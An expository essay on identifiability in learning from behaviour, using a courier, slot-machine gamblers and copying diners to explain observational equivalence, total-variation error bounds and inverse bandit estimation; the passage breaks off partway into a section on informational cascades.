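# When an agent behaves the same in different environments, and what can be learned from watching it

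## When two environments produce the same behaviour

People often learn about something hidden by watching someone who acts on it. A health researcher works out how doctors weigh risks from the treatments they choose, and an engineer who wants a car to drive itself records good drivers and tries to recover what they were aiming for. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives these and other examples. But if two possibilities lead to exactly the same behaviour, an observer cannot tell from that behaviour which one is true, however long they watch and however good their statistics are. Econometricians worked this out in the 1940s and called it the identification problem.

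A courier drives from a depot to a hospital every morning. She can cross the river by a bridge, which takes 15 minutes, or by a tunnel, which takes 20 minutes in one version of the town and 40 in another. She knows the times, so she takes the bridge in both versions. A road engineer has to decide whether to widen the tunnel, but his only evidence comes from a camera at the depot gate that records which way she turns. The recordings are the same in both versions, so he can't tell from them whether the tunnel takes 20 minutes or 40, however long he runs the camera.

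### The terms

The courier is the agent, whom some papers call the demonstrator, expert or teacher. The engineer is the learner, who watches the agent and tries to infer something from her behaviour. The environment is everything outside the agent's choice that determines what she sees and what her actions lead to, including payoffs, so the two versions of the town are two environments. The tunnel's crossing time is a hidden input, a fact that differs between the environments and that the learner does not observe. The agent may or may not observe a hidden input, and in this example the courier does.

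A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, Armstrong (2018) lets the situation include the agent's whole history of actions and observations, while Kang uses only the current state. The courier's policy depends on neither, since she takes the bridge with probability 1. A reward function assigns each action in each state a number for how good it is for the agent. The courier's reward could be minus the number of minutes she spends on the road.

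The two central terms come from econometrics. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, call two possibilities observationally equivalent if they give the observed data the same probability distribution. A quantity is identifiable if the full distribution of the data would determine it, so that any two equivalent possibilities agree on it. They describe anything the distribution does not determine as "not a possible object of statistical inference".

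The share of mornings on which the courier takes the bridge is identifiable from the gate recordings, but the tunnel's crossing time is not. If the engineer knows that she always takes the quickest route, he can still rule out any tunnel time under 15 minutes. The crossing time is then partially identifiable, because the data narrow it to a set of values rather than a single one.

Whether two environments are equivalent depends as much on the data as on the environments. Timing one trip through the tunnel with a stopwatch would be enough to tell the two towns apart.

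### Three ways to the same behaviour

The simplest case is a hidden input that never reaches the agent. Suppose the courier has never driven through the tunnel and nobody has told her how long it takes. Her policy can depend only on what she has seen and heard, so the crossing time can't affect her choices. In a related way, people who copy the crowd in front of them can hide their own knowledge.

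This courier could find out by trying the tunnel, but Armstrong describes environments that an agent cannot tell apart whatever she tries. In one, she chooses between two actions, and a separate coin toss decides the outcome of each. In another, a single toss at the start, which she never sees, settles the outcomes of both actions. She acts only once, and either action gives her even odds in both environments. Only two agents who shared the same hidden toss and took different actions could discover the difference by comparing outcomes, because a pair of outcomes that occurs a quarter of the time with separate tosses never occurs with a single toss.

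In the opening example the hidden input does reach the agent, and it leaves her best action where it was. Twenty minutes or forty, the bridge wins. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) has a precise term for what is missing here. A variable carries a "response incentive" if every optimal policy must react to some change in it, which takes both a means of reacting and a reason to. In the paper's example, a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online has a means and a reason to take account of the number of graduate students, but no reason to take account of how the reviews of a recent paper went. An observer of the lecturer's decisions should therefore not expect to learn about the reviews. (The definition does leave room for an agent who is indifferent between two actions and lets an irrelevant fact break the tie, in which case a learner might pick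 up something after all.)

The engineer cannot tell these two couriers apart, because a driver who knows the tunnel's time and a driver who doesn't could both take the bridge every morning.

The remaining way is less obvious, because the hidden input changes what the agent does. Suppose that in one town exactly one of the two routes jams every morning, each equally often, and the courier hears on the radio which one and takes the other. In a second town, neither route ever jams, both take the same time, and she picks one on a whim. In both towns she takes the bridge on half of the mornings, in no pattern, and arrives on time. The radio report determines her route every morning in the first town, but a learner who cannot hear it finds the same frequencies in both towns, even if he also records when she arrives.

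*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that two environments can give identical observations and still respond differently to an intervention. An intervention sets an action from outside instead of watching how it comes about. One cause of the difference is an action that the agent never takes, like the courier's tunnel. The other is a variable missing from the data that affects both what the agent chooses and what follows, which can happen even when the agent takes every action some of the time.

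In Kang's version, the hidden input is inside the agent. Suppose the bridge is worth one unit more to a courier than the tunnel, but each morning she also has small private reasons for and against each route, which Kang models as random draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. She always takes the route that comes out best that day, which is the bridge on 73% of mornings. A second courier has no private reasons but values being unpredictable, and her best policy is to choose at random, with a 73% chance of taking the bridge. Kang proves that the two accounts agree in every state, and for agents who plan ahead, provided that the size of the private reasons matches the weight on unpredictability. A log of the couriers' trips therefore couldn't show which of them had private reasons for her choices.

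### How much the learner loses

Write P₀ and P₁ for the probabilities that two environments give to the learner's whole data set, and x for the data that arrive. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

odds after seeing x = odds before × P₀(x) / P₁(x).

If the environments are observationally equivalent, the fraction equals 1 for every x that can occur. An engineer who initially thinks a slow tunnel is three times as likely as a quick one will still think so after the last recording. Murjani and Patel (2026) prove this for environments whose response depends on the whole past, and call the result "frozen posterior odds" in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*. The proof takes one step, because the two equal likelihoods cancel, and they checked it in Lean, a program that checks mathematics line by line.

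*The Bayesian Way* (2025) points out that a learner's beliefs about an unidentifiable quantity can still change. Suppose the engineer believes, before he looks, that busy towns tend to have slow tunnels. The camera shows him many vans leaving the depot, so he concludes that the town is busy and raises his estimate of the tunnel's crossing time. This is legitimate, but the change comes from his prior belief about busy towns. For any given amount of traffic, his odds between the quick tunnel and the slow one stay the same, and a colleague with a different prior will always disagree with him about the tunnel.

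Most pairs of environments are neither equivalent nor easy to tell apart, and for these the learner needs a measure of how different the data look. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when a single observation is enough to tell which distribution produced it.

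The French-American statistician Lucien Le Cam gave his name to the argument that turns this distance into a limit on the learner; *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) calls its simplest form the two-point argument. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 21*, gives a short proof. Any test the learner could use comes down to a set A of possible data that would make him answer "environment 1". In environment 0 he errs when the data fall inside A, which has probability P₀(A). In environment 1 he errs when they fall outside it, which has probability 1 − P₁(A). The two errors add up to

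1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)],

and the difference in the brackets can never exceed TV, because TV is the largest such difference there is. So the errors sum to at least 1 − TV. If the two environments are equally likely, the learner's chance of being wrong is half that sum, which is at least (1 − TV)/2. By choosing A well he can reach this figure exactly. Adding coin tosses to his test does not help, since that only averages over different choices of A.

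A lower bound on the learner's loss follows in the same way. In *Lecture 7*, Han (2021) assumes there is a number D such that, whatever the learner chooses, his losses in the two environments add up to at least D. When each choice is right in one environment and wrong in the other, D is the loss from a wrong choice. The two distributions overlap by 1 − TV, and on that overlap the data favour neither environment, so any choice gives him an average loss of at least D/2 there. His expected loss is therefore at least D(1 − TV)/2.

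Suppose a wrong decision about the tunnel costs $100,000. The courier takes the bridge every day in both towns, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0. No matter how many mornings the recordings cover, the engineer should expect to lose at least $50,000, the same as if he had ignored them and tossed a coin.

In a contrasting case, the hidden input slightly affects the behaviour. The courier takes the bridge on 50% of mornings in one environment and 52% in the other, and each morning is independent of the rest. The table shows how well the engineer could tell the two environments apart at best, using the normal approximation for all but the first row.

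| Mornings recorded | TV, 50% against 52% | Smallest chance of error | Smallest expected loss | Smallest expected loss if both are 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 49% | $49,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 42% | $42,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 26% | $26,000 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 2.3% | $2,300 | $50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | practically 0 | practically 0 | $50,000 |

After one morning the two cases are hardly worth distinguishing. After ten thousand they have nothing in common.

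Statisticians have a general rule for how many recordings this takes. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) defines the sample complexity of telling two distributions apart as the smallest number of independent samples that keeps the chance of error below a chosen level. If the probabilities of the two kinds of error may sum to at most one in ten, this number grows as 1 divided by the squared Hellinger distance, according to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The squared distance is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the square roots of the outcome's two probabilities. For 50% against 52% it is about 0.0004, so the rule gives roughly 2,500 recordings, up to a constant factor. The normal approximation gives about 6,800. Halving the gap, to 50% against 51%, roughly quadruples that to 27,000.

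At one delivery a day, collecting 6,800 recordings would take more than eighteen years. A quantity can be identifiable, meaning that enough data would eventually determine it, and still be impossible to learn in practice.

### Too few data, or the wrong kind

The last two columns of the table show two kinds of ignorance. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated them by imagining a learner who already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can provide. Anything this learner still doesn't know is due to an identification problem rather than a shortage of data. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, concludes that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, so the learner needs stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

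Koopmans gives an example of complete failure, a market in which he observes only the price and the quantity sold. Suppose that a price rise of 1 truly lowers demand by 1 unit and raises supply by 1 unit, and that both curves shift at random. Someone adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation. In this false equation, a price rise of 1 lowers demand by only a third of a unit. But no statistician could detect the error, because every price and quantity that satisfies the two true equations also satisfies the false one, and the false curve slopes downward as a demand curve should.

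If rainfall affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it, the demand equation can be identified, because any mixture of the supply and demand equations contains rainfall and the true demand equation does not. This works only if rainfall does in fact affect supply and the assumption that it leaves demand alone is true. A learner can fool himself about the second condition, since a convenient assumption makes almost anything identifiable on paper. Koopmans and Reiersol recognized this temptation and insisted that assumptions rest on prior knowledge of the subject, never on the wish to identify a particular quantity.

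The other remedy is an experiment. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a shipping lane for one period after every late delivery on it, in the belief that lateness persists. Because of this rule, the records contain many shipments on the lane, including many late ones, but none sent just after a late one. The theories that lateness persists and that it does not make different predictions only about those missing shipments, so the records cannot test the planner's belief. Sending a single shipment on the lane just after a late delivery would begin to test it.

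An agent can reach every state that matters and still not learn which of two environments she is in. Murjani and Patel show this with a tiny maze in which the agent can wait or run. When she waits, she sees a sign reading "left" or "right", chosen by a fair coin toss. In one model of the maze, running afterwards shows her the same sign again, and in the other it shows the result of a new toss. An agent who always waits reaches every state that matters in the first model, but her odds between the two models never change. If she ran once and saw "right" after "left", that would rule out the first model, while the second gives that sequence a probability of 1/4.

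The same method works for the courier with the radio. If the depot orders her to take the bridge every day, whatever the radio reports, she will be late on half of the mornings in the town where one route always jams, and never in the town without jams. A single late arrival therefore identifies the town with jams. Each punctual arrival doubles the odds in favour of the town without jams, so ten in a row multiply them by 1,024. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* has a corresponding theorem for a family of environments with one step and two actions. One informative intervention identifies the environment and lets the learner reduce regret, the payoff lost compared with the best available choice, to zero.

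During a single run, a learner may not know whether more data would help, because, as Murjani and Patel note, odds that stay at their starting point look just like slow learning. They propose checking beforehand with an algorithm that takes two candidate models and the agent's policy and determines whether any amount of the resulting data could separate the models. If a change of policy would make separation possible, the algorithm identifies the experiment needed. In three of their four test environments, the original data could not separate the candidates, and adding the experiment fixed this in all three. Someone must write down both candidates first, so the algorithm can't guard against a possibility that nobody has thought of.

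### When the limit does no harm

A learner can sometimes choose well without knowing which environment he is in. Suppose a second courier joins the firm and wants to know only which way to drive. She watches the first one, sees "bridge" every morning, and takes the bridge. She loses nothing by not learning about the tunnel, because the bridge is the right choice in both towns. In Han's terms, one choice has losses in the two environments that add up to zero, so D is 0 and so is the lower bound on her loss. Manski states the general condition in terms of dominance: a decision maker who cannot determine the true state has difficulty choosing only if no action is at least as good as the others in every state that remains possible.

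The engineer has to decide without knowing whether the tunnel is slow or quick. Suppose that leaving a slow tunnel alone costs $100,000 and widening a quick one wastes $50,000. If he must pick one course and wants to limit his worst-case regret, he should widen, which limits it to $50,000. Manski shows that he can do better by choosing at random. If he widens the tunnel with probability two-thirds, his expected regret is about $33,000 in either case. An engineer who trusts his prior odds and maximises his average payoff has no reason to randomise, and takes whichever course looks better at those odds.

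Ignorance that is harmless in one environment can also cause problems in another. When the bridge closes for repairs, the second courier needs the fact that she could previously do without. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a similar medical example. An AI system chooses between two treatments to maximise an outcome that also depends on blood pressure. Observers see the results of both treatments and assume that the system predicts them correctly. They want to know what it will do for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level.

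Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that the system might be using. Both assign the same probabilities to everything the observers have seen. With blood pressure fixed, though, the first model puts the average outcome at 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, while the second puts it at 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The system would therefore choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second. Its past behaviour narrows the possible advantage of treatment 1 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, but that range still includes both signs, so the observers cannot rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which observers can rule a choice out. Loosely, they have a better chance when the new situation was already common in the environment where they watched the system.

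## Watching a gambler choose among slot machines

A gambler faces a row of slot machines. Each machine pays a random amount around its own average, and he doesn't know any of the averages. Playing a machine that has paid poorly so far might show that it is better than it looked, or it might waste a coin. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, because "one-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. They measure the gambler's regret, which is how much less he wins than someone who plays the best machine from the start. Under a good method of play, regret grows more slowly than the number of pulls, so the average regret per pull shrinks towards zero.

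In the inverse problem, a learner watches the gambler and tries to estimate what the machines pay, seeing which machine he pulls each time but never a payoff. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, stated this as the inverse bandit problem, and Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, worked out how accurately anyone can solve it. According to *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025), researchers have studied this problem far less than the question of how to play.

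Once the gambler has settled on a machine, watching him reveals as little as watching the courier who takes the bridge every morning. But unlike her, he starts out not knowing what each option pays, and the observer can watch him find out. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could recover an agent's payoffs by watching it while it learns instead of afterwards. In bandit problems, the answer depends heavily on how the gambler learns.

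### One try on each machine

Suppose machine A pays 10 coins every time and machine B pays 6. The gambler tries A, tries B, and then sticks with the better one, so the learner sees A, B, A, A, A and so on. If B paid 1 coin instead of 6, the learner would see the same sequence. The learner can tell that A pays more than B, but not whether the gap is 4 coins or 9.

He can't recover the general level of the payoffs either, since adding 100 coins to both machines wouldn't change any of the choices. Guo and colleagues avoid this second difficulty by telling the learner what the best machine pays on average, but not which machine it is. The learner then only has to estimate how much less each of the other machines pays.

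Randomness in the payoffs helps a little. If each payoff varies around its average on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 coins, a gambler who tries each machine once will keep the better one with probability 71% when the gap is 4 and 90% when it is 9. A learner who already knew that A was better could take the gambler's choice as weak evidence about the gap, but would still be wrong at least 41% of the time. Watching ten thousand more pulls would not help, because the gambler decides only once and then repeats that choice. Watching a hundred gamblers would help far more, since about 71 would keep the better machine if the gap were 4 and about 90 if it were 9.

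Charging a fee to use machine A would also let an observer tell how much the other machine pays. If the gambler knows that A pays 10 and the other pays 6, he leaves A once the fee exceeds 4. If he knows that the other pays only 1, he stays until the fee exceeds 9. A single pull with a fee of 5 is therefore enough to tell the two cases apart.

*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to online advertising. The advertiser is the gambler and the advertising slots are her machines. Everyone can see the slots' changing prices, but only she sees what an advertisement earns her. From each choice, the learner infers that the slot she picked was worth at least as much to her, net of its price, as any other slot, allowing for her mistakes. A cap on her total regret limits how large those mistakes can be. The learner keeps every set of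 values that fits these inequalities and picks the slot that would be best under the largest share of those sets.

Alaei and colleagues prove that, with k slots and an advertiser whose regret after T rounds stays below f(T), the learner's regret grows no faster than k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T. This guarantees that the learner plays well, but the values may remain only partially identifiable. For example, if the fee on machine A never rises above 3, the gambler stays at A whether B pays 6 or 1.

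### A gambler who explores on a schedule

Without fees, the learner has to rely on the way the gambler explores. It is not enough that the gambler plays well and tries every machine many times, as Guo and colleagues show with a simple counterexample called explore-then-commit. A gambler who plans to play T rounds pulls machines at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, then commits to the machine with the highest average so far. His regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), whatever the machines pay, so his loss per round tends to zero.

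Suppose the gambler plays a million rounds and explores for the first 10,000, pulling each of two machines about 5,000 times. Machine A pays 1 coin on 60% of pulls, and machine B pays 1 coin on either 50% or 30%. In both cases, the chance that he commits to the wrong machine is negligible. The learner therefore sees 10,000 random pulls followed by 990,000 pulls of A, whether the gap in winning rates is 0.1 or 0.3. The gambler, however, knows B's winning rate to within about a percentage point.

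His exploration is uninformative because he fixed its length in advance. The learner can estimate a gap only if the gambler behaves differently when the gap is different, for instance by giving up on a very bad machine sooner than on a mediocre one.

### How accurate an estimate can be

Even with a more responsive gambler, accuracy has a limit. Guo and colleagues consider machines that pay 0 or 1, with winning rates between 1/4 and 3/4. Let E[n] be the number of times the gambler is expected to pull some inferior machine. For any method of estimating that machine's winning rate, there are two environments such that, in at least one of them,

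average error ≥ (1/16) × min(1/√E[n], 1).

With one expected pull, this gives an average error of at least 0.0625. The minimum falls to about 0.006 with 100 expected pulls and about 0.0006 with 10,000. To halve this minimum, the gambler must pull a machine four times as often.

The proof applies the two-point bound to two environments that differ only by ε in the winning rate of one machine. The gambler can observe this difference only when he pulls that machine, so the total variation distance between the two sets of data is at most ε√(8E[n]/3). If ε is about 0.31/√E[n], the distance is at most one half, and the learner's average error must be at least ε/4 in one of the two environments. This is about 0.077/√E[n], and Guo and colleagues round the constant down to 1/16.

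They also remark that the same bound holds for a learner who sees every payoff. It measures how little anyone can learn from a few pulls, so a learner who sees only the choices may do much worse. With explore-then-commit and 5,000 pulls of machine B, the bound allows an average error as small as 0.0009. But if the learner can't tell a winning rate of 50% from one of 30%, his best compromise is to guess 40%, which is off by 0.1 in either case, more than a hundred times the bound.

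### Reading the gap from the moment the gambler gives up

Guo and colleagues show that a learner can come close to the bound with two standard kinds of gambler, provided he knows their methods. Both gamblers keep an average for each machine and a margin of uncertainty around it, which shrinks as they pull the machine more often. After n pulls in a game of T rounds, the usual margin is

C(n) = √(2 log T / n).

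A gambler who uses successive elimination pulls all the remaining machines in turn. When a machine's average falls behind the leader's by at least twice the margin C(n), he drops it for good. The learner looks for the last pull of that machine. The difference between the two averages was below 2C(n) just before the gambler dropped the machine and reached that threshold one round later, so it must have been very close to 2C(n). The learner uses 2C(n) as his estimate of the gap.

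In a game of a million rounds, 2C(n) is about 10.5/√n. If the gambler drops machine B after about 440 pulls, the learner infers a gap of 0.5, and if he drops it after about 11,000, the learner infers a gap of about 0.1. The learner can do this without seeing any payoffs, because the gambler takes longer to drop B when the gap is smaller.

The second gambler follows an upper-confidence-bound rule. He adds the margin to each machine's average and always pulls the machine with the highest total, which favors machines he has rarely tried. He never drops a machine for good, so the learner looks for the last time he pulled B and later went back to A. When he pulled B, its total was at least as high as A's, and when he returned to A, the order had reversed. The two totals must have been nearly equal, so the difference between the averages was close to the difference between the margins. Suppose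 B had 1,000 pulls by then and A had 900,000. The margins are 0.166 and 0.006, so the learner estimates a gap of 0.16.

For both gamblers, the average error is at most a constant times √(log(E[n]√K)/E[n]), where K is the number of machines. Apart from the logarithm, this bound shrinks at the same rate as the lower bound and the error of someone who records every payoff and averages them.

A learner can't reliably estimate an inferior machine's gap from the number of pulls alone, without the details of the gambler's method. The number of times a good gambler pulls the machine is roughly log T divided by the square of the gap, multiplied by a constant that depends on his method and can vary from machine to machine. For example, a successive-elimination gambler whose margins are twice as wide as usual drops a machine with a gap of 0.2 after 11,000 pulls, which is when a gambler with the usual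 margins drops one with a gap of 0.1. Guo and colleagues show that the error of an estimate based only on pull counts doesn't shrink however long the game lasts.

A learner who knows the form of the rule but not the width of the margins is in a better position. His estimates of the gaps are all wrong by the same factor, so he can still tell that one machine's gap is twice another's, which is enough for many purposes.

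### Why a better gambler is harder to learn from

With two machines, the gambler's regret is the gap between their average payouts multiplied by the number of times he pulls the worse one. The lower bound and both estimators depend on that number, so Guo and colleagues can express the learner's error in terms of regret. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is proportional to √(gap/regret), so for a given gap, halving the error requires four times as much regret.

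A skilled gambler rarely pulls the worse machine. When the machines' average payouts differ by 0.1, an upper-confidence-bound player pulls it about 2,800 times in a million rounds and about 4,100 times in a billion. Watching him for a thousand times as long therefore reduces the lower bound on the learner's error by only 18%.

Guo and colleagues tested this by widening the gambler's margins. They simulated two machines with average payoffs of 1 and 1/2, ran each game for between 500 and 5,000 rounds, and repeated each game 100 times. Wider margins led to more regret and better estimates. When they plotted the squared error against regret, the results for two widths fell on one line, and doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error. In a game with four machines, the worst machine was the hardest to estimate because the gambler abandoned it first.

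They also applied the method to a search for a good way to charge batteries, where each charging protocol is a machine and the battery's lifetime is the payoff. The estimates for 20 protocols improved as the search went on. This is a plausible use, since someone with an old log of experiments might want to know how good the rejected protocols were without running them again. But the lifetimes came from curves the researchers had fitted to a mixture of experiments and physical simulations, and they chose the search algorithm themselves. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work when the learner has to guess how the log was produced.

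A gambler with more regret isn't necessarily more informative to watch. With a gap of 0.1, a learner can infer the size of the gap by watching the upper-confidence-bound player, whose regret is about 280 coins over a million rounds, but not by watching the explore-then-commit player, whose regret is about 500. Chan and colleagues describe a gambler who plays badly but reveals every payoff when payoffs are either 0 or 1. He stays with a machine after a win and moves to another after a loss, so the learner can infer from each move what the previous pull paid.

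Suppose this gambler has two machines that win 60% and 50% of the time. He spends 44% of his pulls on the worse one, and over a million rounds he wins about 44,000 fewer coins than if he had always pulled the better one. By counting how often he stays with each machine, the learner can estimate both winning rates to within about a tenth of a percentage point, including their overall level, which can't be learned from the other gamblers' choices. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot using these choices could help him. If the robot sees only which machine he asks for and decides which one to pull, the pair can match the lowest regret that any gambler could achieve alone.

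### Recovering what the gambler believes

Guo and colleagues left open what happens when the gambler chooses at random, as people often do. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study this case in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. They estimate the gaps in payout that the gambler believes in at each moment, rather than what the machines actually pay. His beliefs may be wrong, but they determine what he does, so his choices are much more direct evidence of his beliefs than of the actual payouts.

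Their model is close to Thompson sampling, a popular method in which the gambler draws a plausible value for each machine from his current beliefs and pulls the machine with the highest draw. Thompson sampling gives no simple formula for the probability of each choice, so Petriconi and colleagues use a family of methods that approximate it. The gambler has an estimate mₐ of what machine a pays and an uncertainty sₐ about that estimate. He pulls the machine with probability

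qₐ = v((mₐ − κ)/sₐ),

where v is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and κ is a common threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A machine gets more pulls if he thinks it pays well. If his estimate lies below the threshold, it also gets more pulls when he is unsure of it.

The learner can run this formula backwards. He applies the inverse of v to each probability, multiplies by the uncertainty, and subtracts the result for one machine from the result for another. The unknown threshold cancels, leaving

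mₐ − m_b = sₐ v⁻¹(qₐ) − s_b v⁻¹(q_b).

He can also work out the uncertainties, because in this model they depend on how often the gambler has pulled each machine, not on what it paid. If the machines are independent, and the initial uncertainty and the payoffs both have variance 1, then a machine's uncertainty after n pulls is s = 1/√(1 + n).

Suppose the gambler has pulled machine A 15 times and machine B 3 times, so his uncertainties are 0.25 and 0.5. He now picks A with probability 80%. If v is the cumulative normal curve, v⁻¹ is 0.84 for A and −0.84 for B, so he must believe that A pays 0.63 more than B.

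This recovery is exact if the gambler follows the formula and the learner knows the curve v, the probability of each choice in every round, the gambler's initial uncertainty, and the spread of the payoffs, and each of these conditions matters. Petriconi and colleagues also consider a second curve, which comes from another approximation to Thompson sampling. With that curve, the same 80% would mean that the gambler believes in a gap of 0.83 instead of 0.63. The learner can't tell from that round alone which gap the gambler believes in, because each belief leads to the same odds under its own curve.

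It is also hard to see how the learner would know the gambler's choice probabilities, since he sees only one choice per round and the probabilities change as the gambler learns. Petriconi and colleagues suggest that the gambler work in batches, keeping his probabilities fixed for a few hundred or a few thousand pulls before updating his beliefs. The learner can then estimate the probabilities by counting choices. With four machines and 20,000 rounds, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true probability for batches of 2,000, and within 9.4 points for batches of 500. Larger batches also slow the gambler's own learning, so here too, improving the learner's accuracy leaves the gambler worse off.

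Small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the estimated gap while the gambler is undecided. In the example with A and B, mistaking 80% for 81% changes the gap from 0.63 to 0.66. Once he has nearly settled on one machine, very different beliefs produce nearly the same behaviour, so small errors matter much more. If he picks A 99% of the time, with the same uncertainties, the estimated gap is 1.74, but if the learner takes the probability to be 99.9%, it rises to 2.32. If B doesn't appear in the batch at all, the estimate is infinite.

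Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the gambler pulls a machine other than his most frequent choice and both machines have a reasonable probability. They call the share of such rounds the coverage. Their main guarantee is that the total error on these rounds, divided by the number of all rounds, tends to zero if the gambler's regret grows slowly enough. But this figure also falls when the gambler settles on one machine and fewer rounds count, so the average error on the rounds that do count need not fall.

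Their simulations mostly support the theory. With four machines whose average payoffs were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the learner recovered the gambler's beliefs to numerical precision when the learner had the exact probabilities. When the learner had to estimate the probabilities from batches, larger batches generally reduced the error. Petriconi and colleagues also applied the inversion to gamblers who used Thompson sampling and two other randomised methods, none of which fits the formula exactly. With two or four machines, Thompson sampling gave the smallest errors of the three. But the learner had the exact probabilities in these tests, and the researchers kept only the runs in which the gambler's odds stayed close enough to the formula for their theorem to apply. In one test with eight machines, only three runs of one method qualified.

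Another, more realistic learner estimated the current odds from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices. His estimates generally improved as the gambler settled down, but by then few rounds remained from which he could infer a gap. Wrong assumptions about the gambler's initial uncertainty caused the largest errors early in the game and mattered less as the pulls accumulated.

### A gambler who stops too early

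A learner who recovers the gambler's beliefs perfectly will inherit any mistakes in them. Some of these mistakes last forever, because the gambler stops collecting the evidence that would correct them.

Suppose one machine pays half a coin every time, and the gambler knows it. A second machine pays one coin or nothing, and he initially considers every winning rate equally likely. He cares only about the next pull, and he plays the second machine whenever it looks at least as good as the first. He therefore keeps playing it until his losses outnumber his wins, then leaves for good. If the machine wins 70% of the time, he should never leave, but there is a 3/7 chance (about 43%) that he eventually will. He is most likely to leave after losing the first pull, when he estimates the winning rate at one third.

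A learner who knows this rule can work out how many pulls won and lost from when the gambler leaves. If he leaves after one pull, that pull lost, and if he leaves after three, he won one and lost two. The learner then knows exactly what the gambler knows, which is very little. Leaving after one pull is twice as likely with a winning rate of 40% as with 70%, so seeing it doubles the learner's odds in favour of 40%, the wrong answer, and the odds stay there. A learner who assumes that the gambler knows the machines, as many versions of inverse reinforcement learning do, will conclude that the unknown machine is worse.

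A gambler who plans ahead can have the same problem as this short-sighted one. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shopkeeper who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can choose among a limited number of prices. Each price is a slot machine, and each customer is a pull. The shopkeeper plans ahead and follows the best possible policy, but he values money today more than money later. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, recount Rothschild's finding that such a seller is not, in general, certain to learn the truth eventually. At some point another experiment costs more today than its discounted benefits are worth, and he stops experimenting. Banks and Sundaram later proved a theorem, described in *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (2012), that whenever an optimal player who discounts the future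 selects a machine, there is a positive probability that he will stay with it forever.

Harrison and colleagues show how a seller can also get stuck while he keeps selling. He knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so he can't learn which is right from sales at that price, however many customers he sees. If he puts the probability of the second formula at two thirds, a price of exactly 1 maximises his expected revenue from the next customer. He learns nothing from charging that price, so he keeps charging it. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so he permanently gives up 8% or 6% of his revenue, depending on which is right. Someone watching his prices might think he had decided which formula was right, when he is still unsure.

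The seller can solve this problem by avoiding prices at which the two formulas nearly agree. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who does so finds the correct formula exponentially fast, and they construct two policies whose total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

Unlike a learner who can only watch, one who can pull the machines has this remedy. In Chan and colleagues' version, the gambler names a machine and a robot decides which machine to pull. If the robot always pulls the machine the gambler has named most often, they can get stuck on the inferior one, because the gambler never sees the results that would change his mind. Chan and colleagues have the robot try every machine now and then, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise follow the gambler's most frequent request. As long as the gambler most often names the machine with the best results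 so far, the pair's average regret tends to zero, even though the robot never sees the payoffs.

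## A line of people who copy one another

The gambler in the previous section learned from the machines, and his observer learned by watching him. People choosing a restaurant or a medical treatment often learn in both ways, combining the little they know with what they see others choose. Each person watches the people ahead and is also an agent whom the people behind watch. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed in 1992 that sensible people in this position can all settle on the wrong option. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed the same in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (1992). They called it an "informational cascade" when a person's best choice is to copy those ahead, whatever her own information suggests.

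Suppose one of two restaurants, A and B, is better, and at first each is equally likely to be the better one. People arrive one at a time, and each chooses once. Each person has a private tip that points to the better restaurant 70% of the time, independently of everyone else's tip. Each newcomer sees all the earlier choices but none of the earlier tips, and wants only to eat at the better restaurant. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own tip.

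### Why the third person ignores her own tip

A tip for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a tip for B divides them by the same amount.

The first person has only her tip, so her choice reveals it. Suppose she chooses A. If the second person also has a tip for A, he chooses A. If he has a tip for B, the two tips cancel and he follows his own, choosing B. So his choice reveals his tip too.

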